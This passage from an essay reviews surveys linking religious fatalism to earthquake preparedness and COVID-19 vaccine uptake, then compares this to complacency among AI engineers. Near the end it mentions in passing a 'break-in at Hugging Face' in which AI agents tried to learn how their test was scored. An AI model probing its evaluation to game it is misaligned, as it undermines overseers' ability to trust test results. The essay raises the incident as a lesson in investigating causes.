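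The paper concludes that fatalism weakens the effect of perceived risk on preparedness. In this sample, students who saw a greater risk felt *less* prepared, so weakening the effect is not necessarily harmful. Among the most fatalistic students, the effect was too weak to be statistically significant. For students whose sense of risk was well above average, the model predicts no difference in preparedness between the more and the less fatalistic. Trust in God may have steadied some frightened students, but a survey taken at a single time cannot show this or that fatalism made anyone careless.

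Poverty complicates all these comparisons, because poor people may be more fatalistic and also less able to afford precautions. Durmaz and Çapik (2023), in *Are Health Fatalism and Styles of Coping with Stress Affected by Poverty?*, surveyed 382 people in Turkey. Poor people averaged 56.9 on a health fatalism scale that runs from 17 to 85, and the others averaged 53.9. The difference is real but small, so poverty probably accounts for only part of any link between fatalism and neglect. More fatalistic people scored higher for helplessness under stress but also somewhat higher for optimism, so fatalism may affect different people quite differently.

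*Correlates of earthquake cognitions and preparedness behavior in a victimized population* covered 461 adults from different households in the Turkish town of Erzincan, 16 months after a major earthquake. Fear, a sense of control and educational background predicted how well they had prepared.

### Vaccines and mosques during COVID-19

Most Muslims in Malaysia follow the Ash'ari school of theology, so research there is the closest available to a study of Ash'aris. *Acceptability for COVID-19 vaccination* (2022) reports an online survey of 1,856 Malaysian Muslims in April and May 2020, before any vaccine was available. Of those who scored low on religious fatalism about health, 61.9% said they would definitely get vaccinated, compared with 53.5% of those who scored high. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for income, attitudes to vaccines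 and other factors.

Adjusting for distrust of vaccines may hide part of the effect of fatalism, since some people may distrust vaccines because they think their health is in God's hands. Fatalism probably had at most a modest effect on what people intended to do, and nobody yet knew what they would do when a vaccine arrived.

Answers to individual questions are more revealing. More than half of the sample (57.6%) agreed that they could control a small health problem but only God could control a big one. A strict Ash'ari would disagree, because he thinks God creates small health problems too. Only 3.6% of this largely devout sample agreed that they did not need to try to improve their health because it was up to God, which is the complacency argument applied to health.

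The survey combined such answers into one fatalism score, although they were only weakly correlated. The score's reliability was 0.49, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want. Low reliability would be expected if believing in God's control and giving up on effort are different things.

More fatalistic people were sometimes more willing to take precautions. *Behavioural Determinants of COVID-19-Vaccine Acceptance in Rural Areas* asked people in six countries whether catching COVID-19 was purely a matter of God's will or chance, so that their own actions made little difference. In Tanzania, 38% of people who accepted the vaccine agreed, compared with 13% of those who did not accept it. The reported difference was larger in Bangladesh (80% against 27%), but the article's text on Bangladesh contradicts itself, so those figures are less reliable.

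In five of the six countries, people who accepted the vaccine were more likely to think that God, or the gods, approved of it. What people think God wants them to do may therefore matter more than what they think he has decreed. This should suit Ash'aris, who base duty on God's command.

Other research found the effect the complacency argument predicts. In *How Does Digital Media Search for COVID-19 Influence Vaccine Hesitancy?*, religious fatalism was associated with greater reluctance to get vaccinated. *Identifying the determinants of non-injection of covid-19 vaccine* quotes a 67-year-old man interviewed in Urmia, in north-western Iran, who said, "If God wills me to die, these vaccines can do nothing", and added that if God did not want him to die, he could catch COVID-19 a thousand times and survive.

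This is almost exactly the idle argument that Chrysippus answered. The man gave it as a reason for not getting vaccinated, not as an excuse after a disaster, which shows that some people do reason this way. But most Iranians are Twelver Shi'is, so it is not evidence about Ash'aris in particular. The researchers in Urmia also found ordinary obstacles, such as poor information and vaccination centres that were hard to reach.

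The Indonesian province of Aceh is devout and mainly Shafi'i. *Paradox of Protective Behaviors Among Muslim Men* asked men there why they still went to the mosque early in the pandemic. One man said he feared the creator of the virus more than the virus, and another said nothing happens to anyone without God's permission. But most of the men said they went because they thought their area was free of COVID-19. Some also said prayer in the mosque was a duty whatever the circumstances. A few kept their distance from others while they prayed, which is roughly what al-Ghazali would have advised.

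Trust in the government may explain willingness to get vaccinated better than theology does. *COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance among University Students and Lecturers* compared Indonesian provinces. People in Aceh and Maluku had little trust in the government's handling of the crisis and were less willing to get vaccinated than people in West Java and West Nusa Tenggara, who trusted it more. Aceh, West Java and West Nusa Tenggara are all overwhelmingly Muslim, so being Muslim cannot explain the difference between them.

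### From earthquakes to AI

None of these studies asked about AI, and the comparison with earthquakes is imperfect. People can only prepare for an earthquake, but they can decide whether to build an AI system and when to release it. An ordinary believer also can't prepare for losing control of AI in the way they can store bottled water for an earthquake. Carelessness would matter most among engineers, executives and regulators, but the earthquake surveys questioned mainly students.

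The Turkish results suggest that a sense of helplessness is a bigger danger than belief in decree, and people can feel helpless about AI without believing in God. An engineer treats the outcome as fixed when he says that a rival will build a dangerous system if his own company does not. He may be right about the rival, but if he concludes that his own precautions are pointless, he makes the same mistake as the man in Urmia, except that he attributes the outcome to competition rather than to God.

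Scholars who have applied kalam to AI, such as Hamid, Can, and Amin and colleagues, mostly appeal to human duty. None uses God's decree as a reason to leave AI alone. However, the research in Pakistan suggests that popular beliefs about fate can differ a good deal from scholarly ones.

That research also suggests that belief in fate may do harm after an accident, by keeping people from looking for the cause. An official who attributed the break-in at Hugging Face to fate, as the Pakistani policeman did with crashes, would never have asked why the agents were trying to find out how their test was scored. He might have taken every ordinary precaution beforehand and still left the same weakness in place for the next test.

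A useful survey would ask AI engineers separately whether God has decreed what AI will do, whether precautions are usually followed by less harm, and whether they trust their employers and governments. An Ash'ari can consistently say yes to the first two questions. Researchers could then compare the answers with the engineers' behavior, such as how often they report faults.
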